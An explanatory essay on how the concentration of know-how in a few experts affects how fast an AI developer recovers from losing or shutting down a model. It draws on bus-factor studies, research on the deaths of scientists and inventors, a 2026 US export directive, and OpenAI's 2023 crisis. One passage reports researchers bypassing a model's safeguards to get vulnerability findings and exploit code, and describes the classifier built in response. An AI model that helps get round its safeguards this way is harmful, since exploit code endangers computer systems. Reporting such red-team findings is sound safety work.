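# How Dependence on a Few Experts Affects Recovery from the Loss or Shutdown of an AI System

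## What has to be rebuilt when an advanced AI system is lost?

A small number of developers make advanced AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and each new system takes specialists months of work on very expensive hardware. A developer may lose a system because a fire or a saboteur destroys the files, a government orders the company to switch the model off, the people who built it leave, or the company stops operating. Money can replace some of what is needed to rebuild the system, mainly chips and electricity, but people who have done the work before are harder to replace. A factory can keep every drawing of a product and still be unable to make it once the workforce has retired, and an AI developer may face the same problem.

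It is hard to say what would have to be rebuilt, because no developer has publicly reported rebuilding a frontier model (one at or near the best capability of its time) after losing both the model and the team. Evidence has to come from milder cases at AI companies, from outsiders who reproduce published models, and from fields such as nuclear weapons and aircraft manufacture, where programmes have stopped and had to start again.

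### The parts of a working system

A finished language model is made up of its weights, which are numbers learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its training data or the people who trained it.

Making the weights takes much more. The developer needs a vast body of text, code and images for the early stages of training, then smaller, more carefully made sets of example answers, human ratings and practice tasks. It needs code to filter the data, split one calculation across thousands of chips and test the trained model. It also needs a computing cluster, which consists of those chips and the network, cooling and power that let them work as one machine. Finally, it needs a training recipe,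 which is the data mixture, code, settings and order of steps used to train the model.

Training starts with pretraining. Engineers cut the text into short pieces called tokens and set the weights to random values. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training code scores it on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The usual score, called the "loss", is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, the code shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this for weeks or months.

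Chips fail during a run of that length, so the code regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume. Sometimes the loss jumps for no obvious reason. Someone then has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some data or change a setting, and the cluster wastes money if it sits idle or continues a bad run in the meantime. Before the full run, the team will have tested its settings on much smaller models, because it cannot afford many attempts at full size, and judged which results would hold at that size.

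A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Developers make it usable through further training, in which they show it good answers, reward answers that human or automatic graders prefer, and let it practise on problems with checkable solutions, such as programming tasks. Deployment also requires software that serves the model to many users at once, monitoring for misuse, and filters around the model.

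That outer layer can matter as much to a customer as the weights do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes two products that share one underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. A company that lost the classifiers would no longer have Fable 5, even if it kept the shared weights and could still offer Mythos 5.

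### Know-how and its holders

Training a model takes know-how as well as a written recipe. Know-how is the practical ability to make the recipe work, including the parts nobody has written down. Some of those parts are unwritten only because nobody found the time, and a diligent colleague could document them in an afternoon. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, an engineer who sees a bump in a loss curve and judges that it will pass may well be right nine times in ten, yet be unable to state the rule she is applying.

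A holder is a person who can perform a given critical task without help. Someone who has only read the notes or sat beside the expert during the last run is not yet a holder. A critical task is a single point of knowledge if it has only one holder, or so few that they could all be lost together.

Software engineers measure this danger with the bus factor (or truck factor), the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project. If a project stalls as soon as nobody is left who can do one of its critical tasks, its bus factor is the number of people who can do the most thinly staffed task. Suppose a laboratory has 300 technical staff and forty critical tasks. At least ten people can do each of the first thirty-nine tasks, but only two can do the fortieth, which is keeping the network between the chips stable at full scale. The bus factor is two, and it would still be two if the laboratory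 hired another hundred people for the other thirty-nine tasks.

The figure is the number of people whose loss would stall the work. It doesn't show how likely they are to leave, and colleagues who trust each other often leave together. It also doesn't measure how long the stall would last. The people who remain may relearn the missing task in a week or in two years, and that difference is most of what matters to anyone who depends on the system.

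Recovery time runs from the loss or shutdown of a system until an equivalent one works again. Restoring saved weights brings back the same model. Retraining produces a different one, because the random starting values and many small details differ, so "equivalent" can then mean only that the new model does about as well on the same tests. Recovery time also depends on whether the developer aims to match the lost model or to catch up with competitors who never stopped. Matching the lost model may become easier with time, as chips improve and other groups publish their methods, but catching up may not. A company that needs customers will probably care more about catching up.

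### Five kinds of loss

Losses differ mainly in whether the weights survive and whether the team does.

| Kind of loss | What survives | What the developer must rebuild | Likely slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access cut, everything kept | Weights, data, code, cluster, team | Little or nothing | Permission to switch back on |
| Weights lost, team kept | Data, code, cluster, know-how | The weights | A new training run |
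| Team lost, weights kept | A model that still runs, and the files | Know-how | Hiring and relearning |
| Weights and team both lost | Perhaps data, code and cluster | Weights and know-how | Relearning, then training |
| Long halt, people drift away | Files and weights, while someone maintains them | More know-how with each year | Depends on the length of the halt |

If a company loses a model's weights but keeps the team that built it, the result is mostly an expensive delay, and a good backup shortens that delay to the time needed to copy files. Losing the team while keeping the weights is harder to notice, because the model still answers questions and customers may see no change for months. The loss becomes apparent when something breaks that the remaining staff do not understand, or when the company needs a successor model.

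A halt is a deliberate stop to training or running AI systems, whether a developer chooses it or a government orders it. At first, it only cuts off access to them. If it lasts, the developer gradually loses its team as people take other jobs and forget details. Meanwhile, the software that the old code depends on changes.

The slowest missing part sets the recovery time. Restoring several parts side by side takes as long as the slowest of them, and training cannot start in earnest until all are ready. Roughly:

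recovery time = the longest of (chips, data, code, people) + training + testing

Suppose a training run takes four months, later training and tests take two, and the cluster, data and code are intact. A developer that has lost only its weights recovers in six months. If it has also lost its team and needs twelve months to assemble people who can do the work, recovery takes eighteen. Doubling the number of chips might, at best, cut the run to two months and the total to sixteen. A spare copy of the data would save no time because the original is intact.

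Lost know-how also adds time because inexperienced people waste runs. If a new team has an even chance of success on each full-size attempt, it will need two attempts on average, and the estimate rises from eighteen months to twenty-two. This calculation is still too simple. A real team would stop a bad run early and learn from it, and getting chips and code working also takes skilled people, so a shortage of them would slow that work too. Even with both complications, the main concern is still the supply of skilled people.

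### The directive of 12 June 2026

In the mildest kind of loss, access is cut but everything is kept. This happened to two frontier models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a US government order to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, the company said that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone while keeping its other models available.

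The order was a letter to one company from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on sensitive technology. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The order covered foreign staff in American offices through the "deemed exports" rule. Under that rule, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, the Miami Herald reported.

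Lawyers doubted that the department had this power, but the directive took the models offline within hours. Mayer Brown pointed out that Commerce had for years advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found that letters of this type were fairly routine in the chip trade but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

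The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary on the Thursday, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws, and it later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrated exploit.

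Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review of the national security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic returned Fable 5 to general service on 1 July, about nineteen days after the shutdown, and restored Mythos 5 for its approved users.

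Anthropic's engineering work in the meantime was modest. It trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company mentions no change to the underlying model. It also promised earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited both the safeguards and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, but Axios noted that it was unclear exactly how the company had met the government's concerns. Nobody outside the talks can say how many of the nineteen days went to the classifier and how many to negotiation.

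Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services one day after the controls ended. When a developer has kept everything, the technical part of recovery can be that short, with nearly all the remaining time spent waiting for permission. Permission can also lapse. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that similar actions could occur again, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

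This is rare direct evidence from a frontier developer, but it hardly applies to the harder kinds of loss. Anthropic still had the weights, so nobody had to retrain the models. The people who built them still worked there, and the rest of the company's service kept running, so staff kept using the skills needed to run it. Nineteen days is also too short for an experienced engineer to forget much. A company that could restart Fable 5 in a day might still need six months to retrain it from scratch, or two years with a new team, and the events of June 2026 don't help to choose between such figures.

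The episode affected know-how only through the treatment of foreign staff, about which little is public. Under the two letters, these employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks, or Fable 5 until the controls ended on 30 June, unless Anthropic obtained a licence. Mayer Brown thought that, on a broad reading, the restriction might also cover the work of foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. Anthropic did not say in either of its statements how many people it had to shut out, what work they stopped doing, or whether their American colleagues kept access.

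Press accounts convey the mood more than they add facts. NDTV, summarising a New York Times investigation, described confusion inside the company, where management changed its explanation several times and one employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" It reported no resignations or delayed projects. In Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. He was guessing on the first night, and the later reports from Axios, Miller and NDTV record no such departures.

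Still, the order points to a way of losing holders that a headcount would miss. Resignations and poaching tend to take people from one team at a time, whereas a rule about citizenship affects every team at once. If the only six people at a laboratory who can keep a full-size training run stable all hold foreign passports, a single letter can remove them together, so the task is a single point of knowledge even though it has six holders. Anthropic has not published how many holders each of its tasks had or who they were, so it is unclear whether any were in that position.

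## How few people know how to build a frontier model?

Published estimates range from a few dozen people to about a thousand, and all of them are personal impressions. AI companies don't publish how many of their staff know how to do each critical task. Firmer evidence exists on the size of the teams at the centre of model training and on how unevenly programmers share the work on software projects with public histories, but it is indirect.

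### Estimates from people in the industry

In early 2025, a venture capitalist recalled in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that an accomplished AI technologist had said maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay does not name the technologist or date the remark. The investor thought the number had since grown as more people took up AI research and open models, but that very few could extend the frontier of what a model can do. A company that only wants to match a model it has lost needs people who know how to make a state-of-the-art model. To catch up with rivals who kept working, it also needs some who can extend the frontier.

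Other guesses about the first ability are a little higher. The Blaze quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) says, without giving a source, that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. Efrati's *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI* says that everyone with expertise in developing such models would barely fit on the bleachers of a high-school gym, which could mean several hundred people or a couple of thousand.

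In 2025, Reuters asked about a narrower group, researchers whose individual contributions could determine whether a model succeeds or fails. Eight sources estimated that there were between a few dozen and around a thousand of them, according to the version of the story in Gulf Times. Someone can make a brilliant contribution to a model without being able to run the whole training effort, and the reverse is also true.

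None of these people seems to have worked from a list or a test. Such an estimate depends on whom the speaker knows, and two estimates that agree may come from the same conversation. Recruiters, founders and investors may also gain when talent looks scarce. Even a careful census of experts would not show how many of them could do each critical task.

Pay, which is sometimes offered as harder evidence, shows that employers think certain people are hard to replace but reveals little about how many such people exist. OpenAI offered a few top researchers $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to stay, Reuters' sources said, while top engineers at big technology firms averaged about $540,000 a year in salary and equity. Part of a retention bonus may pay for keeping algorithmic secrets (unpublished training methods) away from a rival. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent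 Report* (2025) put labour at 29–49% of total costs at laboratories training frontier models.

OpenAI staff have suggested that far fewer people could repeat work the company has already done. Alex Paino, who led machine learning for GPT-4.5's pretraining, indicated that rebuilding GPT-4 would probably take only five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He said OpenAI had in effect already done this by retraining a GPT-4-level model with methods from the GPT-4.5 research programme. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that any such task becomes far easier once you know someone else has done it.

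Paino's figure of five to ten people is encouraging for a developer that loses its weights but keeps its team. But those people would have OpenAI's own cluster and code, and improvements that a much larger group had made in the meantime. A company that had lost its team would need to find five to ten people who could use what the old team left behind, which is harder than it may sound.

### Small teams at the centre

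Nathan Lambert, who worked on the post-training (everything after pretraining) of open models at the research institute Ai2, gathered advice from leaders at frontier laboratories for Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. He reports that the most effective companies keep their core modelling teams small even as the companies grow. They can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but it is much harder to expand the group that makes the final decisions on a model's architecture and data, because every improvement has to fit into one of a few big pretraining runs each year.

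Lambert gives no headcount for these core teams, and his conversations were off the record, so outsiders can't check the claim. The mechanism is still plausible, because if a small group makes a company's largest decisions only a few times a year, most of its staff never get to practise making them.

Lambert gives figures for Tülu 3, a mid-sized project of his own to post-train existing Llama 3.1 models. Ai2's team worked on it from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. The project had more than twenty authors, but Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach. His rule of thumb is that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

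The gap between twenty authors and two to four engineers shows why a technical report's contributor list is a poor count of the people who know how to build the model. The list credits contributions of very different sizes, and it would look the same whether three or fifteen of the people on it could run the project again. It also credits the work of discovery, much of which a second team can skip. Tülu 3 is a mild case, since the team started from models that another company had already pretrained.

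Lambert also advises companies to avoid information silos, both between teams and around individuals, so that people can build quickly on what worked for their colleagues. He concedes in a footnote that some silos are inevitable when the best employees hold so much know-how, but he thinks reducing them is worthwhile. Sharing information should also help a laboratory develop people who could fill in for its experts, since a colleague who knows why the team chose a setting has partly learned how to choose one herself.

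### Measuring the bus factor in software

Software researchers have a more systematic method, based on a project's code change history. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) work out who knows each file, then estimate how many of those people the project can lose.

For each file and each developer they calculate a degree of authorship:

degree of authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

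FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number of changes by everyone else. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. Avelino and colleagues then divide each score by the highest score on that file. Every developer whose result is above 0.75 and whose original score is at least 3.293 counts as an author, so a file can have several.

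Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it five times, and Ben then changes it ten times. Ana scores 4.44 and Ben 4.36, so both count as authors, and Ana is slightly ahead even though Ben has made twice as many changes. After Ben makes ten more changes, he scores 6.00 and she scores 4.23. Her score is now 0.71 times his, so she no longer counts as an author.

The second stage is a greedy procedure, which takes the biggest available step each time without looking ahead. The program removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then checks how many files still have at least one author. It repeats this until fewer than half do. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

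In a hypothetical training codebase of ten files, Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Chloe of files 8 to 10. Without Ana, six files still have an author. The program removes Ben next, which leaves only Chloe's three, so the truck factor is two.

Suppose file 9 holds the code that restarts a run after chips fail. If only Chloe leaves, eight of the ten files still have authors, so the program doesn't flag a problem. But nobody who remains can do a task that the run depends on. Measured by the critical task that the fewest people can do, the codebase has a bus factor of one, and the estimate of two is too high. Developers who reviewed the method objected that it treats every file as equally important.

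Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%. Linux, the operating system kernel, had the highest at 57. The scores depended heavily on which files they counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, scored 250 with the thousands of short installation scripts that volunteers had contributed, and 2 without them.

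They also asked the developers and got usable replies from 62 projects. In 84% of the clear answers, developers at least partly agreed that the program had picked out the main developers. Only 53% at least partly agreed that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said others could take over.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) tested that confidence in a follow-up study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. They examined 1,932 popular projects, 57% of which had a truck factor of one. They treated a developer as gone if the project's latest change came at least a year after that person's last one. By that measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their main developers. Of those, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new main developer took over.

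In 86% of the surviving projects, a single new person was enough, and in 64% that person arrived within a year. In just over half, all the new main developers had contributed before the loss. In a survey of the people who took over, 53% said they did so because they were already using the software. Lack of time was the most common obstacle, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code.

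Some of the losses may have been temporary. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers in open-source communities, cites an earlier analysis of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers stopped contributing for at least a year. In that analysis, those who left had a 35–55% chance of coming back. Avelino and colleagues' own checks suggest that a one-year cut-off wrongly counts about 18% of main developers as having left.

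It's hard to say whether a frontier developer would do better or worse than 41%. It can pay for replacements, which most volunteer projects cannot, and one developer in the 2016 survey said his funded project would hire more people if its main authors left. But a company that keeps its training code secret can draw immediate successors only from people who already have access to it, whereas anyone can study an open-source project before taking it over.

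### What the measure can and can't tell about AI

The existing measurements of AI software cover public tools. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, found a truck factor of 149 for TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks, and 6 for AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. Their authorship formula differs from the one used in 2016 and takes into account the number of lines added, how recently the developer worked on the file and the file's size. It also gave 604 for Linux and 455 for the web framework Rails, up from 57 and 9 in 2016. Growth may explain part of the rise, but the formula and the choice of files probably explain more. TensorFlow's 149 is therefore weak evidence that many people know its code well.

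Less popular software looks much more fragile. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and uses a cruder measure, the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's changes. About 84% of the projects had only one developer, though many of these are presumably personal experiments that nobody else needs. The study also describes a common error, counting one person with two e-mail addresses as two people, which makes projects seem safer than they are.

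AI teams do depend on small tools of this sort. In *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), a study of the risks companies run with open-source software, an AI engineer described a tool his team used to label training data. Nobody maintained the tool after its developer graduated, and eventually the team could install it only with a list of software versions that the engineer happened to have saved on his own computer.

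Nobody outside a frontier developer can run these programs on its private code, and even if they could, the results would leave out much of what matters. Change histories record only edits, so they don't show that an engineer looked at a jump in the loss and rightly decided to wait, or that a team leader rejected a data mixture after seeing results from small models. The person whose judgement is most valuable might hardly ever edit a file. One programmer told Avelino and colleagues that the real worry is the loss of institutional memory, which no automatic system can measure unless all of a project's communication is public.

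Code written by AI weakens the measure further, because a developer can now add a file without understanding it. Cury and Avelino simulated this by removing 39% of the lines that developers had added to some files, the average share they had found people copying from ChatGPT. Of 120 truck factors, 87 changed, and all but one of those fell, typically by two people. The simulation assumes that people learn nothing from lines they copy, which underestimates what a careful reviewer learns. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no reweighting can fix the measure, because developers who understand the code fully, partly or not at all can now leave the same record of edits. He offers no new data, and I expect authorship to keep some value where people still write or closely review the code. But a laboratory that wants to know who has the knowledge would do better to ask people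 to perform the task.

### Concentration in one company and in the world

Having few experts in one company is a different problem from having few in the world. Suppose twelve developers each have ten people who can keep a full-size training run stable. That makes 120 people worldwide, so the knowledge is in little danger of disappearing. But a developer that loses its own ten has none left, and its recovery time depends on how fast it can hire or train others.

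Worldwide, the know-how has spread. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. That is a rough guide to the number of serious developers, since some companies with plans may not be at the frontier and some frontier developers may not have published one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it projected about thirty such models by the start of 2027. One company may account for several of them, but each training run gives more people practice at that scale.

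Chinese developers are the best evidence that knowledge of how to build a frontier model isn't confined to a few American labs. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. By July 2026, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI could increasingly compete with the most advanced products of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). According to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month caused the most intense alarm about AI since DeepSeek shook financial markets in January 2025.

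We can't tell from test scores how many people at each of these companies could lead a training run, but each company must have at least some. Many Chinese developers release their weights for anyone to download. This spreads the ability to run and adapt a model much further than the ability to make one, because the weights come without the training data or the team's experience.

People carry know-how between companies when they change jobs. Reuters reported that Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, recruited twenty OpenAI employees before its public announcement in February 2025. Within months it had a team of about sixty from OpenAI and other laboratories. A move like this leaves the former employer with fewer people who have the know-how, but the number worldwide can stay the same, or rise once the newcomers train their colleagues.

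Employers try to slow such moves. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they receive their normal salary but have no active work. A developer that had lost its team might have to wait up to a year for one of these researchers to start, however much it offered.

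## What happens to a technical programme when key people go?

When a company loses its best engineers and then releases a disappointing model, the departures may have caused the disappointment, or bad management may have caused both. Readers can rarely tell which from news reports about AI companies. Economists have avoided this problem by studying losses unrelated to how the work was going, mostly early deaths and, in one case, a political purge. These studies cover scientists, inventors and ordinary start-ups, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to an AI laboratory.

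Most of the studies compare two changes. The researchers follow the colleagues of someone who died, along with a matched group whose colleagues lived, and calculate:

effect of the loss = change in the affected group − change in the matched group

Suppose the affected colleagues go from 10 papers a year to 9, while the matched group goes from 10 to 10.5. The death reduced the colleagues' output by 1.5 papers a year, about 14% of what they would otherwise have written. This assumes that the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount if nobody had died. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed the same trend in the years before the death.

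### Losing people and losing equipment

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs wrecked university laboratories. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two events to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities. When a department lost a tenth of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies) and was still lower in the long run. The same proportional loss of facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

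A university with money can rebuild a laboratory, but it can hire a great physicist only if one is willing to come. Waldinger found that dismissing star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals, because stars attract other successful scientists. The damage may also have persisted partly because capable scientists abroad had good reasons to refuse a job in Nazi Germany. An AI company that loses staff today doesn't usually face that obstacle when recruiting.

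Equipment can matter for longer than Waldinger's result suggests. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines about a hundred fires, floods and similar disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America. It matches 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% less, and on average they showed no sign of recovery even twenty years later.

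Scientists suffered lasting harm when they lost things they had made themselves. A fire in Santa Cruz in 2002, for example, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only things they could buy again had at most two weak years. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that Waldinger's bombed departments recovered partly because a department, unlike an individual who has lost their life's work, can renovate and bring in new scientists.

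Like the genetic strains, an AI developer's filtering code, test suites and cleaned datasets are not for sale, but a backup protects them. The studies of lost people are a better guide to losing know-how, which no backup fully covers.

### What a close colleague takes away

When a scientist dies, colleagues may lose skills they needed for a project, a partner they had learned to work with, or someone whose reputation brought them opportunities. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) tried to find out which of these losses matters. They studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly and the medical-school colleagues who had written papers with them, a total of 5,267 pairs of scientist and coauthor. After the death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and stayed down.

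Close and recent coauthors lost somewhat more than others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. That counts against missing skills as the main problem, since people in the middle of a project with the star should then have suffered most. Coauthors also lost no more when the star had been well connected to the main public funder of medical research, which counts against the idea that they missed the star's influence. The coauthors who worked on topics most similar to the star's did lose more. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace.

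A larger study covers people more like the engineers at an AI company, most of whom are not eminent professors. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower.

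Here the breakup of the team seems to explain most of the damage. Co-inventors lost more if they had worked a lot with the person who died. The loss was much smaller when Jaravel and colleagues counted only the patents that survivors had produced without that person. Partnerships also seemed to become more valuable as two people learned to work together over several projects, and an equally qualified replacement would start without that shared experience.

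Jaravel and colleagues also looked at inventors who had worked at the same company as the deceased inventor but had never shared a patent with them. These coworkers suffered no measurable harm. Their patenting rose slightly, perhaps because the death opened a promotion or freed resources. Companies don't seem to stall when one typical inventor dies, even though that inventor's co-inventors may be affected for a decade.

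*Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) examined 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany and found that colleagues inside the firm made up for even more of the loss. Surviving collaborators patented moderately less on average, but those with the same employer as the dead inventor showed no decline. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. The proposed explanation is that the employer urgently needs somebody to continue the project, so the people best placed to do so can bargain for staff, money or better conditions.

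The American result is somewhat different, with losses of about the usual size among survivors who stayed with their employer. The German sample is much smaller, and the two studies cover different countries and periods, so it is hard to know which result applies better to AI. A frontier developer can do what Poege and colleagues describe by giving its remaining engineers more chips and more people within days.

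The loss of a key person is hard to judge from the output that follows, because output lags behind the work. Jaravel and colleagues found that patents and earnings declined gradually, and most gradually in technologies where patents take a long time to produce. They explain this with a simple model. An inventor succeeds at a rate λ, and losing a partner immediately cuts that rate to s × λ, where s is less than one. If λ is one invention a year and s is 0.8, the inventor now has one success every fifteen months. But if each patent takes two years of work, the patents due in the next two years were already under way, and almost nobody outside will notice the change until those have appeared.

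AI models also take time to make, so a model released four months after a chief scientist resigns may rest on data, experiments and design choices from that scientist's last two years in the job. Outsiders can learn something from the release about how well the remaining staff can finish work, but much less about whether they can plan the next model.

### When newcomers take over

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied research fields after the early deaths of 452 leading life scientists. Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected fields, while everyone else published 8.6% more.

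Collaborators had initially written only about 11% of the papers, so the 20.7% fall in their output and the 8.6% rise in everyone else's combine to a rise of roughly 5% (0.11 × −20.7% + 0.89 × 8.6%). The direct estimate for the whole field was also a rise of about 5%, though it was too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited, and they mostly didn't build on the star's work.

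Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found little sign of gatekeeping, in which stars keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. After a star died, though, the star's allies could sometimes hold newcomers back, especially when they edited journals or sat on committees that awarded funding.

The earlier study found no evidence that coauthors suffered from losing a gatekeeper. The two results are broadly compatible, because a star can give ideas to coauthors while deterring outsiders.

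Something similar could happen inside a laboratory. If a senior researcher has always preferred one architecture, colleagues who want to try another may not ask for the chips until that person leaves. The laboratory might then make better models in the long run, but this would be little help to a company trying to restore last year's model, because that work needs people who understand the old approach.

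It is also harder for outsiders to enter frontier AI than medicine. A biologist from a neighbouring field can read the papers and apply for a grant, but an outsider who wants to improve a secret training recipe must first get a job at the company. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates a field into a few very large teams. Frontier AI resembles big science more than it resembles the small laboratories in their sample.

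### Founders, early staff and whole teams

Several AI developers are young companies, and losing an early employee seems to do more lasting harm than losing a later one. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) compared about 25,000 American start-ups in which a member of the first-year team died with similar start-ups in which nobody did. It defined founders as the best-paid people present from the start, plus the owner if the firm was a sole proprietorship, and early joiners as everyone else who joined in the first year.

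When an employee who had joined in a start-up's first year died, the company had about 6% less revenue and 6% fewer jobs, and the gap was still there ten years later. Losing a founder did more damage overall and made the company less likely to survive. If the person who died had joined in the second year, the company recovered within two or three years. Choi and colleagues think this is because first-year staff develop and remember the company's unwritten routines. The start-ups they studied were in many industries, and few could have offered a replacement millions of dollars.

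Each of these deaths removed only one person. When a group leaves together, the people who would normally cover for a missing colleague are gone too, but the group takes its shared experience with it. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on their teams later produced fewer and less influential patents, but those who moved to a new company together became more productive.

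A buyer or rival that hires a whole team may therefore gain more than it would by hiring the same people one by one. If the company they left replaces ten people who had worked together for years with ten excellent people who have never worked together, it will replace the individual skills sooner than the team's shared experience.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The clearest threat of a group departure from a frontier developer came at OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest, and a few senior researchers followed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman a new laboratory and promised jobs to any colleagues who wanted to join them. By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board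 resigned. Late on Tuesday, the company agreed to take Altman back, and most of the board left.

OpenAI delayed the opening of its store for customised chatbots from that month to January. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, and in September it released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. These releases do not show how OpenAI would have coped with losing its staff, because almost everyone stayed.

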